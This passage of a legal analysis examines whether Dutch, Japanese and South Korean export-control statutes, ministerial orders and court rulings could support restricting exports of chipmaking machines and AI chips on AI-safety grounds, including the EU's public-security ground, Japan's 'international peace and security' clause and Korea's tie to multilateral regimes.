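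A lithography machine with a light source of 193 nanometres or longer needs a licence if the smallest feature it can print is 45 nanometres or less and its error in aligning one layer with another is no more than 1.50 nanometres. The feature size is the wavelength multiplied by 0.25 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles over which the lens gathers light. An immersion machine, which has water between the lens and the silicon, can reach an aperture of about 1.35. At 193 nanometres, that gives a feature size of about 36 nanometres, so the machine needs a licence if its alignment error is also within the limit. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 has a feature size of about 52 nanometres, so it does not need a licence.

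These thresholds depend only on what the machine can make, regardless of the buyer's plans. A minister concerned about AI could use the same ones, since the most capable AI chips also require very fine features. Few companies would notice that the reason had changed. Schreinemacher expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

Exporters apply to Customs for a licence. The minister is the competent authority but has authorised the Central Import and Export Office, a part of Customs, to take the decisions. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs commissions the office's work. An application must identify the destination, the recipient and the end user, and officials can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister may attach conditions to a licence. The minister may also withdraw it for reasons of national foreign and security policy, and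 doesn't need evidence of a military customer to do so.

The office's established practice is less suited to AI safety. According to the explanatory note of 2008, officials mainly look for assurance that the end use will be civilian, or that any military use is acceptable, and they consult the intelligence services about suspect programmes and buyers. A commercial chip plant with no military customers would pass that check. If the minister wanted the office to refuse exports to such a plant because of what others might later do with AI, the office would need new instructions and different expertise.

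### The reasons in the explanatory note

Schreinemacher's main argument in the note is that uncontrolled exports of the equipment affect public security interests, including international peace and stability, because it is used to develop and produce advanced chips. Those chips, she writes, can make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications, and others can use them to develop sophisticated weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. The government therefore needs to check the end user and the end use in advance to prevent undesirable applications. The note also describes the licence requirement as proportionate, in a single sentence.

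Neither the order nor the note mentions artificial intelligence. The letters "AI" appear in the technical annex, but they stand for aluminium there.

Schreinemacher then wrote that, besides the risks connected with advanced weapons systems, uncontrolled exports may have "other, significant implications" for the public security interests of the Netherlands and its allies in the long term.

Read by itself, this wording could include AI safety. The word "besides" shows that these implications are something other than weapons development. Article 9 uses the term "public security", and the reference to the long term fits a danger from AI systems that nobody has built yet. The wording also does not mention a hostile state.

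But the sentence identifies no danger. An unexplained reference to other implications could not show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, and it would not count as the "precise reasons" that Article 9 requires. The 2023 order also does not need the sentence, because the military argument is enough to support every item on the list. A court could therefore uphold the order without deciding what the sentence means.

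Readers at the time interpreted the order in geopolitical terms. *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests* (van der Putten, 2023) criticised the Dutch government for leaving unclear which security interests were at stake and how exports threatened them. Van der Putten, a Dutch researcher, inferred three likely concerns: that China might use advanced chips to harm Dutch security, for instance through cyberattacks; that its armed forces threatened stability in Asia; and that exports could affect the balance of power between China and the United States. All three depend on what the Chinese state might do, rather than on risks that AI poses regardless of who uses it.

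### The letters to parliament

A letter that Schreinemacher had sent to parliament on 8 March 2023 gives a better clue to the government's reasons. In it, the minister restated a framework from December 2022 with three goals for export controls on chip technology (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). The government wanted to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable end uses such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction, to prevent "undesirable strategic dependencies in the long term", and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

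The explanatory note, published less than four months later, does not mention dependence or technological leadership, but it uses the same phrase, "in the long term", for implications it does not name. The minister was most likely concerned that the Netherlands and its allies might one day depend on a rival for chips, and expressed this in the terms of Article 9. The government never confirmed this explanation, but it fits the documents better than an unstated fear of AI.

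If this reading is correct, it gives only limited support to an AI-safety control. It shows that a Dutch minister was willing to treat a non-military danger as a matter of public security. According to the letter, the government also weighs each licence application against all three goals, so officials already consider more than weapons. But strategic dependence and technological leadership are close to economic interests, which cannot by themselves justify a restriction on public security grounds. The government presented security as the starting point for all three goals, and it may have omitted two of them from the note to avoid that objection.

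The government came closer to AI safety in its answers of 1 November 2024 on the bill to amend the Strategic Services Act. Members of parliament had asked for examples of the technologies the bill might cover and the uses it was meant to prevent. The government named technology and software for AI, quantum computers, semiconductors and biotechnology. Its primary concern was military applications, but it added that others could use such technology to threaten the continuity, integrity and confidentiality of vital infrastructure in the Netherlands, and so endanger national security.

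This example is the strongest Dutch evidence for a non-military reading of the minister's power. Criminals and terrorists can also attack a power grid, and the government did not limit the example to states. The bill concerned software and technology, but the government confirmed in the same answers that the conditions were identical to those for goods under the Strategic Goods Decree, so the example should also be relevant to machines.

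The government's description supports the misuse argument in the machine case much more than an argument based on fear of losing control of AI. It referred to technology that someone deploys in an undesirable way, which suggests a person with a harmful purpose. In its answers, the government also described AI as something a company might export, and it did not discuss AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. A court would give the answers some weight as evidence of how the government understood its power when parliament extended it to software, but they could not settle the meaning of public security, which is a question of EU law.

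### How the list and the reasons changed

The government has changed the order three times since 2023. In October 2024 it issued a separate order for other technologies, including AI chips.

| Order | In force | Main change | Reasons in the explanatory note |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | First national list of chipmaking equipment | Advanced military applications, weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction, plus other long-term implications |
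| September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | More lithography machines | Advanced military applications |
| October 2024 (separate order) | 1 December 2024 | AI chips, quantum computers, metal 3D printers and other items | Advanced military applications, plus the Dutch position in international supply chains |
| January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | Measuring and inspection equipment, more deposition machines, lithography software | Advanced military applications and "undesired (military) end use" |
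| November 2025 | 25 November 2025, with effect from 15 November | Many items move to the EU list, and the separate order lapses | Risks to public security, with no further detail |

In September 2024, Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) extended the licence requirement to lithography machines with an alignment error of up to 2.40 nanometres. The minister, by then Reinette Klever, gave only the military reason for the change and did not repeat the 2023 note's reference to other long-term implications. She replaced the technical annex but not the note. The reference therefore still belongs to the original order, but it does not clearly extend to the machines she added.

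The separate order a month later put AI hardware itself on a Dutch list. Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024) required a licence for chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The annex names graphics processors and neural processors, and its technical notes refer to artificial neurons. Klever justified the controls by military applications and the place of the Netherlands in the supply chain, and did not mention AI as a danger. A chip control based on AI safety would need a similar technical threshold but an entirely different explanation.

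Klever's next order, the *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2025), enlarged the list considerably. It also named the amended Strategic Services Act as an additional legal basis, which made the authority for controlling electronic transfers of software and technology clearer. Klever changed the reasons slightly, dropping the reference to weapons of mass destruction and writing that buyers could use advanced chips for "undesired (military) end use". Because "military" is in brackets, the phrase could also cover civilian uses that the government considers undesirable. But Klever gave no example of such a use, and the brackets alone are a weak basis for a new ground of export control.

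In September 2025 the European Commission added many of the Dutch items to Annex I. The Dutch government then adjusted its own rules through Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). It repealed the separate order, since everything on it, including the AI chips, was now in Annex I. It also removed the most precise immersion lithography machines from the chipmaking order, along with the pellicles and several deposition machines. None of the types of machine that Schreinemacher listed in 2023 remains on the national list, which now contains only items that Klever added, such as the less precise immersion machines and the measuring equipment.

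The November 2025 version still appears to be in force in December 2026. Members of parliament have asked about American pressure this year, and Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, answered questions about the MATCH Act in May (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, 2026) and again in June (Sjoerdsma, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026).

From 2023 to 2025, the list of controlled items grew and the explanations became shorter. Military use is the only danger the notes describe in any detail, and none of them mentions the risks of AI itself.

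### Whether other member states can follow

A company could avoid a national control by supplying the same equipment from another member state. Article 10 of the Regulation addresses this by allowing an authority elsewhere in the EU to require a licence for an item on a national list once the Commission has published that list. The authority does this by informing the exporter that the item is or may be intended for "uses of concern" with respect to public security or human rights. A company in another member state needs a licence for an item on the Dutch list only after its own authority has told it so, because the Dutch list does not become law there.

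The Dutch minister can list a class of machines without making any finding about a buyer, but a German authority using Article 10 would have to connect the particular machine with a use that worries it. To justify a control on AI-safety grounds, it would have to argue that the machine may be intended for an attack planned with the help of AI by someone the buyer has never met, which stretches the wording considerably. Another government that shared the Dutch concern would have a stronger legal basis if it adopted its own list under Article 9.

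In the letter of March 2023, Minister Schreinemacher told parliament that no member state had yet used Article 10, which was new in the 2021 Regulation. The minister doubted that others would follow the Netherlands soon, because few countries have chipmaking equipment and most member states had no direct reason to control it.

It is unclear whether any of them later used Article 10 for the Dutch items. No case is known, but notices to individual exporters need not be made public. In October 2024 Klever wrote that other EU countries had already taken measures similar to the separate order on chips and quantum technology, but this probably refers to their own national lists. The issue has largely disappeared for the 2023 machines, because companies throughout the EU now need a licence for those listed in Annex I. Agreement at EU level eventually did what Article 10 was supposed to do, but it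 took more than two years and relied on commitments connected with the multilateral regimes. A Dutch control based on AI safety alone might take much longer to gain such support.

### What an order for the machine case would have to say

A minister who wanted to control chipmaking machines on AI safety grounds would first have to check where the machines are listed, because Article 4 of the decree applies only to goods outside Annex I. The most advanced lithography machines are now in Annex I and need a licence anyway, so a Dutch order for them would be unnecessary and beyond the minister's power. AI safety could matter for those machines only as a reason to refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. For equipment still on the national list, the minister could add AI safety to the reasons for an existing control. A new order based on AI safety alone would make sense for a type of machine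 that neither list covers.

The operative text could closely follow the 2023 text. It would cite Article 4 of the decree, and Article 2(5) of the Strategic Services Act for software and technology, and it would define the machines by technical thresholds. The explanatory note would have to be very different, and repeating the 2023 sentence about other significant implications would not be enough. The minister would need to name a military use to establish dual-use status, then make clear that the control had a different reason. The note would have to explain how chips from these machines make more capable AI possible, how someone could use that AI to cause mass harm, and how the harm could reach people in the Netherlands, and it would have to present evidence that the threat is genuine.

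The note should also give criteria for judging licence applications. If every buyer of the machines contributes equally to the danger, officials have no basis for granting one application and refusing another, and the licence requirement becomes either a formality or a hidden ban. The minister could avoid this by making licences depend on something officials can verify, such as a chipmaker's undertaking to sell AI chips only to data centres that screen their customers. The order already allows conditions on licences, but so far the government has envisaged them mainly as a way to ensure that goods reach their stated destination and are put to their stated use. Conditions about the chipmaker's own customers would go considerably further.

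The minister could probably issue such an order without new legislation. The decree and the act delegate the power in the same broad terms as Article 9, and neither requires a vote in parliament. The government would have to notify the measure under Article 9, and has told parliament it will estimate the burden on companies whenever it introduces a national control. Its promises of restraint do not limit the minister's legal power, though they might make the decision politically awkward.

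A new Dutch act could not settle whether AI misuse counts as a reason of public security. Parliament could write AI safety into the Strategic Services Act or instruct the government to add it to the decree, but if the Court of Justice held that Article 9 does not cover AI safety, the Regulation would have to change.

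## International peace and security in Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

Japan's export control statute is not subject to any higher law comparable to the EU Regulation. The Diet, the national parliament, decides which reasons justify restricting exports, and it can add new ones. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that officials were blocking exports for a reason the statute did not contain. In 1987 the Diet added the maintenance of international peace and security as a ground for restriction, and this ground now supports Japan's controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. Its wording does not mention armies or weapons, but when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added AI chips to the controls in 2025, it said its aim was to prevent military use.

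### What the cabinet and the ministry decide

Article 48(1) of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires anyone exporting a specified type of goods to a specified region to get METI's permission if a cabinet order lists the export as one "found to interfere with the maintenance of international peace and security". The quotation is from Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949), which incorporates amendments up to 2022.

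Article 25 applies the same test to technology for designing, making or using such goods. It covers technology that a company provides abroad or that a resident of Japan provides to a non-resident. METI can extend the requirement to electronic transmission. The article also covers residents who trade goods that move between foreign countries without passing through Japan.

The Act does not list controlled goods or set criteria for granting or refusing a licence. The goods are listed in Appended Table 1 of the export order, the *Cabinet Order on Export Trade Control* (1949, Japanese Law Translation), which pairs classes of goods with regions. Rows 1 to 15, known as the list controls, cover exports to all regions, according to *リスト規制（貨物）*, a guide from Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC). Row 16 is a catch-all for other goods.

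The classes in the table are broad. Row 7 includes "integrated circuits", a term that on its own would cover the chip in a washing machine. METI narrows each class through an ordinance with technical specifications, and it explains the terms in notices.

METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), an explanatory paper on amendments for critical and emerging technologies, shows how the cabinet and METI divide the work. To control AI chips from May 2025, METI kept the cabinet's entry for integrated circuits and added a specification to the ordinance, based on computing performance and data transfer rate. It clarified in a notice that graphics processors and neural processors are included. For certain cryogenic coolers, by contrast, the cabinet added a new item to its table.

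METI can therefore control many items without new action by the cabinet. According to a National Academies guide to Japanese trade law, a ministerial ordinance may not overrule a cabinet order. But most new chips and chipmaking machines already fall within a class that the cabinet has named. Whether the cabinet has to act depends on the item, not the reason for controlling it, so a minister could use an ordinance to address AI safety as easily as missiles. The ordinance must still serve the purpose for which the Act delegates the power, so the AI safety concern would have to count as a matter of international peace and security.

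The technical wording of the ordinance creates legal risks. Prosecutors charged Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of spray dryers, with exporting them without a licence, then dropped the case just before trial because they doubted that the control covered the machines. By then two of the three people arrested had spent almost a year in detention, and the third had fallen ill in custody and died, according to CISTEC's *大川原化工機事件に係る国家賠償請求訴訟の東京高裁判決（確定）の法解釈部分についての解説* (2025).

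The Tokyo High Court ruled on the resulting claim for damages in May 2025. According to METI's summary of that autumn's changes, *輸出貿易管理令等の改正の概要について* (2025), the ministry then replaced the ordinance's word for "sterilise" with "disinfect" and limited it to chemical disinfection. A control defined by how dangerous an AI system might become would cause more difficulty than the one on spray dryers. An AI-safety control would need thresholds that exporters can measure, like the current ones for chips and machines.

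### Whether the ground requires a military link

Article 48(1) does not mention military use, weapons or hostile states, and the Act has no counterpart to the EU's definition of dual-use items. Going by the wording, a Japanese minister would therefore not have to name a military use for the chip or machine.

The cabinet has named weapons in its rules where it wanted to. Its catch-all rules refer to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its entries for toxic chemicals and microbes refer to agents for military use. Its entries for integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment mention neither weapons nor military use.

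The phrase "international peace and security" also appears in the Charter of the United Nations, and the Security Council has applied it to dangers other than war. In resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to international peace and security and required states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. In resolution 2177 of 2014, it described the Ebola outbreak in Africa as such a threat, although nobody had started the outbreak on purpose. The Council's usage would not bind a Japanese court interpreting a Japanese statute, but the government could cite it as evidence that the phrase has an accepted meaning wider than war. The Ebola resolution would be particularly useful for a case about loss of control, which also involves no attacker.

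Other parts of the Act support a narrower reading. Under Article 27, ministers review foreign investment that might compromise national security, public order or public safety. Article 23, on investment abroad by residents of Japan, treats public order as separate from international peace and security. If international peace and security already covered every serious danger to the public, the Diet would have had little need for the other terms. On this reading, the Japanese ground is narrower than public security in EU law.

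This argument would probably exclude a large AI accident confined to the importing country, because that would be a matter of public safety. It is much less convincing for an engineered epidemic, which would cross borders and could bring governments into conflict over who was responsible.

Article 48(1) refers to "international" peace and security, while Article 10, a separate power, concerns peace and security "in Japan". Article 48(1) therefore seems to be about peace in the wider world, and a Japanese government using it would have to explain why the harm would not stay in one country. That would be easy enough for the gravest AI risks, because people who warn of them nearly always describe them as global.

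### How officials have explained the controls

In 2023 METI added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its ordinance. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by the lawyers Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang (2023), explains that this raised the number of controlled categories from 10 to 33 without any change to the Act or the cabinet order. METI published the draft on 31 March, took public comments until 29 April and brought the ordinance into force on 23 July. Nearly half of the new items were machines for depositing thin films. The others were for lithography, etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection.

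According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), METI added the equipment to maintain international peace and security, a reason that repeats the statute. The summary does not identify any danger, military or otherwise. The political background, according to Nakagawa and colleagues, was that the United States had asked Japan and the Netherlands to match its own restrictions.

An explanation that general could cover AI safety, but it could also cover almost any other reason. The 2023 ordinance is better evidence of how little METI felt obliged to explain than of what it thought "international peace and security" covered. Article 48(1) has no equivalent of the duty in Article 9 of the EU Regulation to give "precise reasons".

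The ordinance also departed from Japan's practice of writing into domestic law only those restrictions that appeared in multilateral control lists, as described in *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*. CISTEC's guide also describes list controls as based on what the multilateral regimes have agreed. But Article 48(1) does not mention the regimes, so METI could change the practice without new legislation from the Diet. The statute does not require controls to be justified by military risk either, so that practice may be just as easy to change.

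METI was more specific in its May 2025 paper on amendments covering AI chips, many more chipmaking machines and other critical and emerging technologies. It said the aim was to prevent the diversion of those technologies to military use, and that Japan was acting in coordination with other countries and as a responsible holder of technology. This is the clearest official statement of purpose for Japan's controls on AI hardware, and it does not help the case for basing controls on AI safety. If the government later defended the same entries by citing the dangers of AI itself, an exporter would quote the paper in court as evidence of a different purpose.

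The idea of a responsible holder of technology is more adaptable. A country that supplies the chips for a dangerous AI system could reasonably see itself as partly responsible for the result, whether or not a military is involved. METI used the expression again in its November 2025 summary, alongside agreements in the multilateral regimes, this time without mentioning military diversion.

The November 2025 changes revised the specifications for integrated circuits and added, among other things, machines for making peptides. Most took effect on 14 February 2026. They amended the export order, the ordinance and various notices, but not the Act. The summary does not mention military use, but that omission does not establish a new policy, because the summary is short and the peptide machines are in the part of the table on biological weapons. Being a responsible holder of technology is not a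 ground in the Act, so it can explain why the government wants to use its power but does not extend that power.

### The 1969 ruling and the 1987 amendment

A Tokyo court has ruled on a case in which the ministry's reason for refusing exports did not match the statute. In November 1968 the organisers of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai applied to export about 1,000 exhibits. In January 1969 the trade ministry, METI's predecessor, refused to approve 19 of them, all of which were subject to restrictions agreed in COCOM, the Coordinating Committee through which the United States and its allies decided, informally and in secret, which strategic goods to keep from communist countries. The organisers sued the state for one million yen in damages.

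At that time, the Act allowed export restrictions only as far as necessary for the balance of payments and the sound development of foreign trade and the national economy. The government argued that following COCOM served those purposes. It said that if Japan did not, its partners might withhold advanced technology, restrict imports of Japanese goods and cut off loans, which would badly hurt Japan's trade-dependent economy.

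The Tokyo District Court rejected this argument in July 1969. In the judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the judges reasoned that the constitution protects the freedom to export as part of the basic right to do business, so they had to interpret the power to restrict exports strictly. The ministry could refuse an export only for "purely and directly" economic reasons, such as balancing supply and demand. A refusal for some other purpose was unlawful even if it had indirect economic benefits.

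The court looked beyond the provision the ministry had cited. It considered witness testimony and found that the real reason for the refusal was to comply with COCOM, whose direct purpose was to slow the growth of the communist countries' military potential. COCOM's understandings could not authorize the refusal, because they had no force as a treaty in international or Japanese law. To enforce them, the government needed a statute that matched their purpose. The judges expressed no view on the political choice of whether Japan should follow COCOM.

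The judges nevertheless dismissed the organisers' claim for damages. They held that the minister had not been negligent, since the law was unsettled and the ministry had long followed this interpretation. The ministry continued to apply the COCOM restrictions, and exporters rarely questioned its decisions, according to a study by the Nomos Corporation. The Supreme Court of Japan (1975) later avoided the constitutional question in a criminal appeal. It found that the COCOM list was not the reason the goods in the conviction needed approval, so that question could not affect the outcome.

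In 1980 the Diet added "security clauses" on technology and capital transactions to the Act, according to *International Law*, a survey of court decisions in the *Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law*. It added a clause for goods in 1987, after the Toshiba Machine affair. Toshiba Machine had sold a Soviet purchasing agency four milling machines for ship propellers that could control nine axes simultaneously, and had passed them off as simpler two-axis machines. The United States complained that the sale had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. In response, the Diet wrote international peace and security into Article 48, amended Article 25 to match, and raised the penalties. The Waseda survey reports that critics called the 1987 amendment "An Amendment to Persuade the U.S.A."

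In March 1988, the Tokyo District Court convicted Toshiba Machine under the 1980 version of the Act. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so the charges concerned cutter heads and software supplied later. The court counted the lack of proof that the machines hindered international peace and security as one of the circumstances in the company's favour. It still convicted the company because the offence was exporting controlled items without approval.

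It seems to follow that the government must establish a threat to peace when it draws up the list, but need not prove it again for every shipment. That would help a government worried about AI, since it could rarely trace a particular catastrophe to a particular machine. But the ruling is weak authority for this point because the defence did not challenge the legality of the controls.

### What the history implies for AI safety

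A court could still use the method of the 1969 ruling. It would look for the real reason behind a control, compare it with the purposes in the Act, and read those purposes strictly because exporting is a constitutional freedom. The Diet changed the list of purposes in 1987, but the constitutional premise remains. METI could not protect a control by repeating the statutory phrase, as it did in 2023, if its officials had testified that their real concern was something else.

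AI safety is much closer to the Act's current ground of international peace and security than COCOM's aims were to the old economic ground. In 1969 the ministry had a strategic purpose but only economic powers. A ministry that feared an AI-assisted epidemic could argue directly that the epidemic would disturb international peace and security, without relying on its side effects. The ruling is therefore no obstacle in principle to an AI-safety control.

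A Japanese government may be tempted to tighten its own rules in response to the MATCH Act and justify this by arguing that American retaliation would otherwise damage the economy. The court rejected almost the same argument in 1969, so this one might also fail. Under the 1987 wording, the government could try a diplomatic argument like the one that succeeded in *Werner*, but the legal justification would then be Japan's foreign relations rather than the danger of AI.

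The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because it came from a court of first instance and the Supreme Court has not confirmed its reasoning. But specialists have continued to take it seriously. *外為法による輸出管理をめぐる論点* (Tagami and Morimoto), an outline of the main disputes about the Act, puts the exhibition case at the top of its list, alongside the limits of a statute that was not written as an export control law.

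The Diet could follow the example of the 1987 amendment and remove the doubt by adding protection against catastrophic harm from AI to the grounds in Articles 25 and 48. Unlike a Dutch statute, such an amendment would settle whether preventing this harm is a permitted purpose for export controls. Exporters could then argue only that the control went further than necessary or violated the constitution.

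### Other powers in the Act

If international peace and security in Article 48(1) proved too narrow, the government could turn to other provisions.

| Power | Who acts | Condition | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 48(1) | Cabinet by order, METI by ordinance | The export interferes with international peace and security | Covers only goods and regions in the cabinet's table |
| Article 48(3) | METI, under a cabinet order | Treaty obligations, international efforts towards peace, economic need, or a cabinet decision under Article 10 | Only to the extent necessary |
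| Article 10 | Cabinet | Particularly necessary for peace and security in Japan | The Diet can end the measures |
| Article 51 | METI | Particularly urgent need | One month |

Article 48(3) allows METI to require approval for exports on several other grounds, including the performance of a treaty or other international agreement that Japan has concluded. No known agreement of this kind obliges Japan to restrict chip exports because of the dangers of AI, and a joint declaration at a summit would probably not count. The court in 1969 distinguished sharply between a treaty and an informal understanding, even one that governments consistently observed.

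Contributing to "international efforts towards international peace" is a more promising ground because it does not require a treaty. Japan has relied on it for export bans against Russia that no Security Council resolution required. If several chip-producing states agreed to restrict exports because of AI risk, and presented this as an effort to preserve peace, Japan could probably join them under Article 48(3). Japan would have more trouble acting alone, since there would be no international effort to contribute to. The machine and chip cases do not assume such an agreement, so this ground would fail in both unless Japan found partners.

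The economic ground in Article 48(3) is worded much like the provision that the court interpreted in 1969. The court did not accept strategic controls on that ground, even though a war would damage the national economy. A control meant to protect human life would have the same defect, even though an AI catastrophe would also damage the economy.

Article 10 allows the cabinet to decide on measures when they are "particularly necessary" to maintain peace and security in Japan. METI can then restrict exports under Article 48(3). The government must seek the Diet's approval within 20 days of introducing the measures or, if the Diet is adjourned or the lower house has been dissolved, promptly at the next session. If the Diet disapproves, the government must end the measures promptly.

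Japan's ban on practically all exports to North Korea rests on a cabinet decision under Article 10. The 2023 version of the export order contains an end date for the ban, so the cabinet has had to keep renewing it. Article 10 does not limit the power to hostile states, but using it against a technology would go well beyond this precedent.

Article 10 has two advantages for AI safety. It concerns danger to Japan itself, so the cabinet would not have to show that the harm was international. It also lets ministers use Article 25(6) to require permission for services that residents of Japan provide to foreign customers. Depending on how the cabinet drafted the order, this might cover some of the maintenance work on chipmaking machines abroad that Japanese companies can still do freely. The disadvantage is the high threshold. "Particularly necessary" suggests something more pressing than the ordinary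 risks behind a control list, and a forecast about future AI systems might not satisfy a sceptical Diet.

Under Article 51, METI may suspend shipments of designated items, or shipments to designated destinations, for up to one month if it finds a particularly urgent need. The article does not limit the kinds of emergency, and METI needs neither a cabinet decision nor a vote in the Diet. If an AI system escaped its developer's control in a data centre abroad, METI could stop chip shipments while the cabinet prepared a measure under Article 10. METI could not lawfully create a permanent control by repeatedly renewing the suspension, because that would defeat the one-month limit.

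### The machine case and the chip case

METI would probably not need the cabinet to act in order to control more chipmaking machines. Row 7 of the table already includes equipment for making or testing semiconductor devices, so METI could add a new class of machine by ordinance, as it did in 2023. It would have to say openly that the control was meant to prevent mass harm by anyone who misused AI trained on the resulting chips. This reason has a good chance of qualifying, given the text of Article 48(1) and the long-standing treatment of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction as a threat to international peace.

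As in EU law, the weak point is that the machine is only indirectly linked to the harm. METI has explained its recent controls by the risk that somebody will divert technology to military use, but a chipmaker that supplies ordinary customers is not doing that. An exporter could argue that selling a machine to such a company does not "interfere" with peace just because someone else may later misuse an AI model. The government's best answer would be that the cabinet order controls exports by class, and that the Toshiba Machine ruling did not depend on proof of harm from the particular goods. A court that followed the strict approach of 1969 might still ask for evidence that controlling this class of machine would reduce the danger.

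METI would also have to reconsider its licences. According to Nakagawa and colleagues, the 2023 rules let exporters use bulk licences, which cover many shipments, to send the newly controlled equipment to trusted countries such as the United States. This makes sense if the concern is a foreign army, but if anyone might misuse the AI, chips made in a trusted country are as much of a concern as chips made elsewhere. METI would then need to explain why it examined exports to some countries less closely.

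The chip case is harder to justify, although METI already controls chips by their performance and could leave the text of the ordinance almost unchanged. For loss of control, the Ebola resolution supports the view that a threat to international peace needs no hostile intent. The ground's origin in Cold War strategic controls, METI's statement about military diversion, and the Act's separate references to public safety weigh against that view. A Japanese court could well conclude that preventing accidents, even enormous ones, is a matter of public safety and therefore falls outside Article 48(1).

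Article 10 would suit the chip case somewhat better, because the cabinet could rely on the danger to people in Japan and the Diet would have a say. Using it would be most credible after a serious incident, when the cabinet would have more evidence than a forecast. Without such an incident, the government would be safer asking the Diet to amend Article 48. The Diet amended that article in 1987, the same year the Toshiba Machine sales came to light, but it had left the gap identified by the 1969 judgment open for eighteen years.

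## Korea's Foreign Trade Act and its tie to international regimes

Under EU and Japanese law, the main question is whether the dangers of AI are grounds for restricting exports. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act also requires the trade minister to list items only in line with controls that a group of states has agreed on. A minister could therefore convince a court that AI threatens national security and still lose the case because no other government had agreed to control the item.

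### The two conditions in Article 19(1)

Article 19(1) of the Foreign Trade Act directs the minister, after consulting other ministries, to designate "strategic items", which then need an export licence. These must be items that need to be restricted for international peace and security and for national security. The minister must also follow the principles of the international export control regimes named in the Act's Enforcement Decree, which is a presidential decree. Until 2024, Article 32 of the decree listed the four multilateral regimes, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Arms Trade Treaty.

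On its own, the security ground would suit an AI-safety control somewhat better than Japan's. It mentions neither weapons nor military use, and because it includes national security, the minister could rely on harm inside Korea as well as on danger to peace between states. An exporter might argue that "and" means an item must threaten both. That reading would rule out few AI controls, because the disasters people fear from advanced AI would very likely harm both Korea and other countries.

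The reference to the regimes limits the minister separately from the security ground. The security ground concerns why a licence is required, while the regimes determine which items the minister may choose for that reason. If every item that endangered security also satisfied the regimes' principles, the National Assembly, Korea's parliament, would not have needed to mention the regimes or have a decree name them.

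How tightly this binds the minister depends on how the word "principles" is read. On a strict reading, the minister may list only what the members of a regime have agreed to list. A looser reading would let the minister add an item that no regime lists, if controlling it served the regime's aims. The Wassenaar Arrangement aims to prevent destabilising accumulations of arms and dual-use goods and, since 2001, to keep them from terrorists. The Australia Group tries to stop exports from contributing to chemical and biological weapons. Preventing someone from designing a pathogen with AI has some connection with these aims, but preventing loss of control over AI has hardly any. Even on the looser reading, therefore, Korean law ties export controls to weapons, a link that the security ground itself lacks.

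In practice the ministry has stayed close to the regimes. The Korean chapter of Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), written by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, notes that the ministry frequently cites them as its reason for amending the list. Other parts of the Act also favour a cautious reading. Article 1 of the Republic of Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (2016), in the English text, says the Act's purpose is to grow the national economy through trade and does not mention security, while Article 10 makes free exports the rule. A Korean court that approached the Act as the Tokyo court approached Japan's in 1969 would treat Article 19(1) as an exception to that rule and would not readily overlook any of its conditions.

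### What changed in 2024

The regimes' consensus rule became a serious obstacle once Russia, a member of Wassenaar, was a target of export controls. The National Assembly responded by passing an amendment on 25 January 2024. The minister may now also designate strategic items under "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto", meaning equivalent to the regimes, as the ministry explained in Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change*. The amended Act took effect on 21 August 2024, according to 김 and 류's comparison of Korean penalties for unlicensed exports of strategic goods.

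The government then amended the Enforcement Decree on 8 October 2024. In the amended version, the Korean heading of Article 32 is "international export control regimes, etc." (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, 2024). The official English heading omits the "etc.", so a reader who relies on the translation could miss that the article now extends beyond the regimes.

In December 2024 the ministry announced that it would add 21 items to the export control list, in fields such as quantum computing, cryogenic cooling and 3D printing. It said that the additions followed discussions within the regimes and that many countries already had similar controls to protect international peace and their own security, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*. The items were added on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade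 Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

The ministry's second reason, which cited what other countries had done on their own, suggests that the members of the regimes had not all formally agreed to the additions, since such a decision would have been enough by itself. The Dutch order of October 2024 covered similar items, which later moved to the EU list, and Korea seems to have taken part in the same informal alignment. Korea's lawyers could have defended the additions under the old wording, as a result of work within the regimes, or under the new wording on equivalent cooperation. The ministry did not have to choose between them, and Chambers describes the 21 items as covered by the regimes.

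The ministry has since used the wording on cooperation in presenting its list. According to *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a client briefing by Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft notice of July 2026 on chips, chipmaking equipment and other items is meant to match the regimes "and comparable multilateral cooperation".

### Whether the minister can act alone

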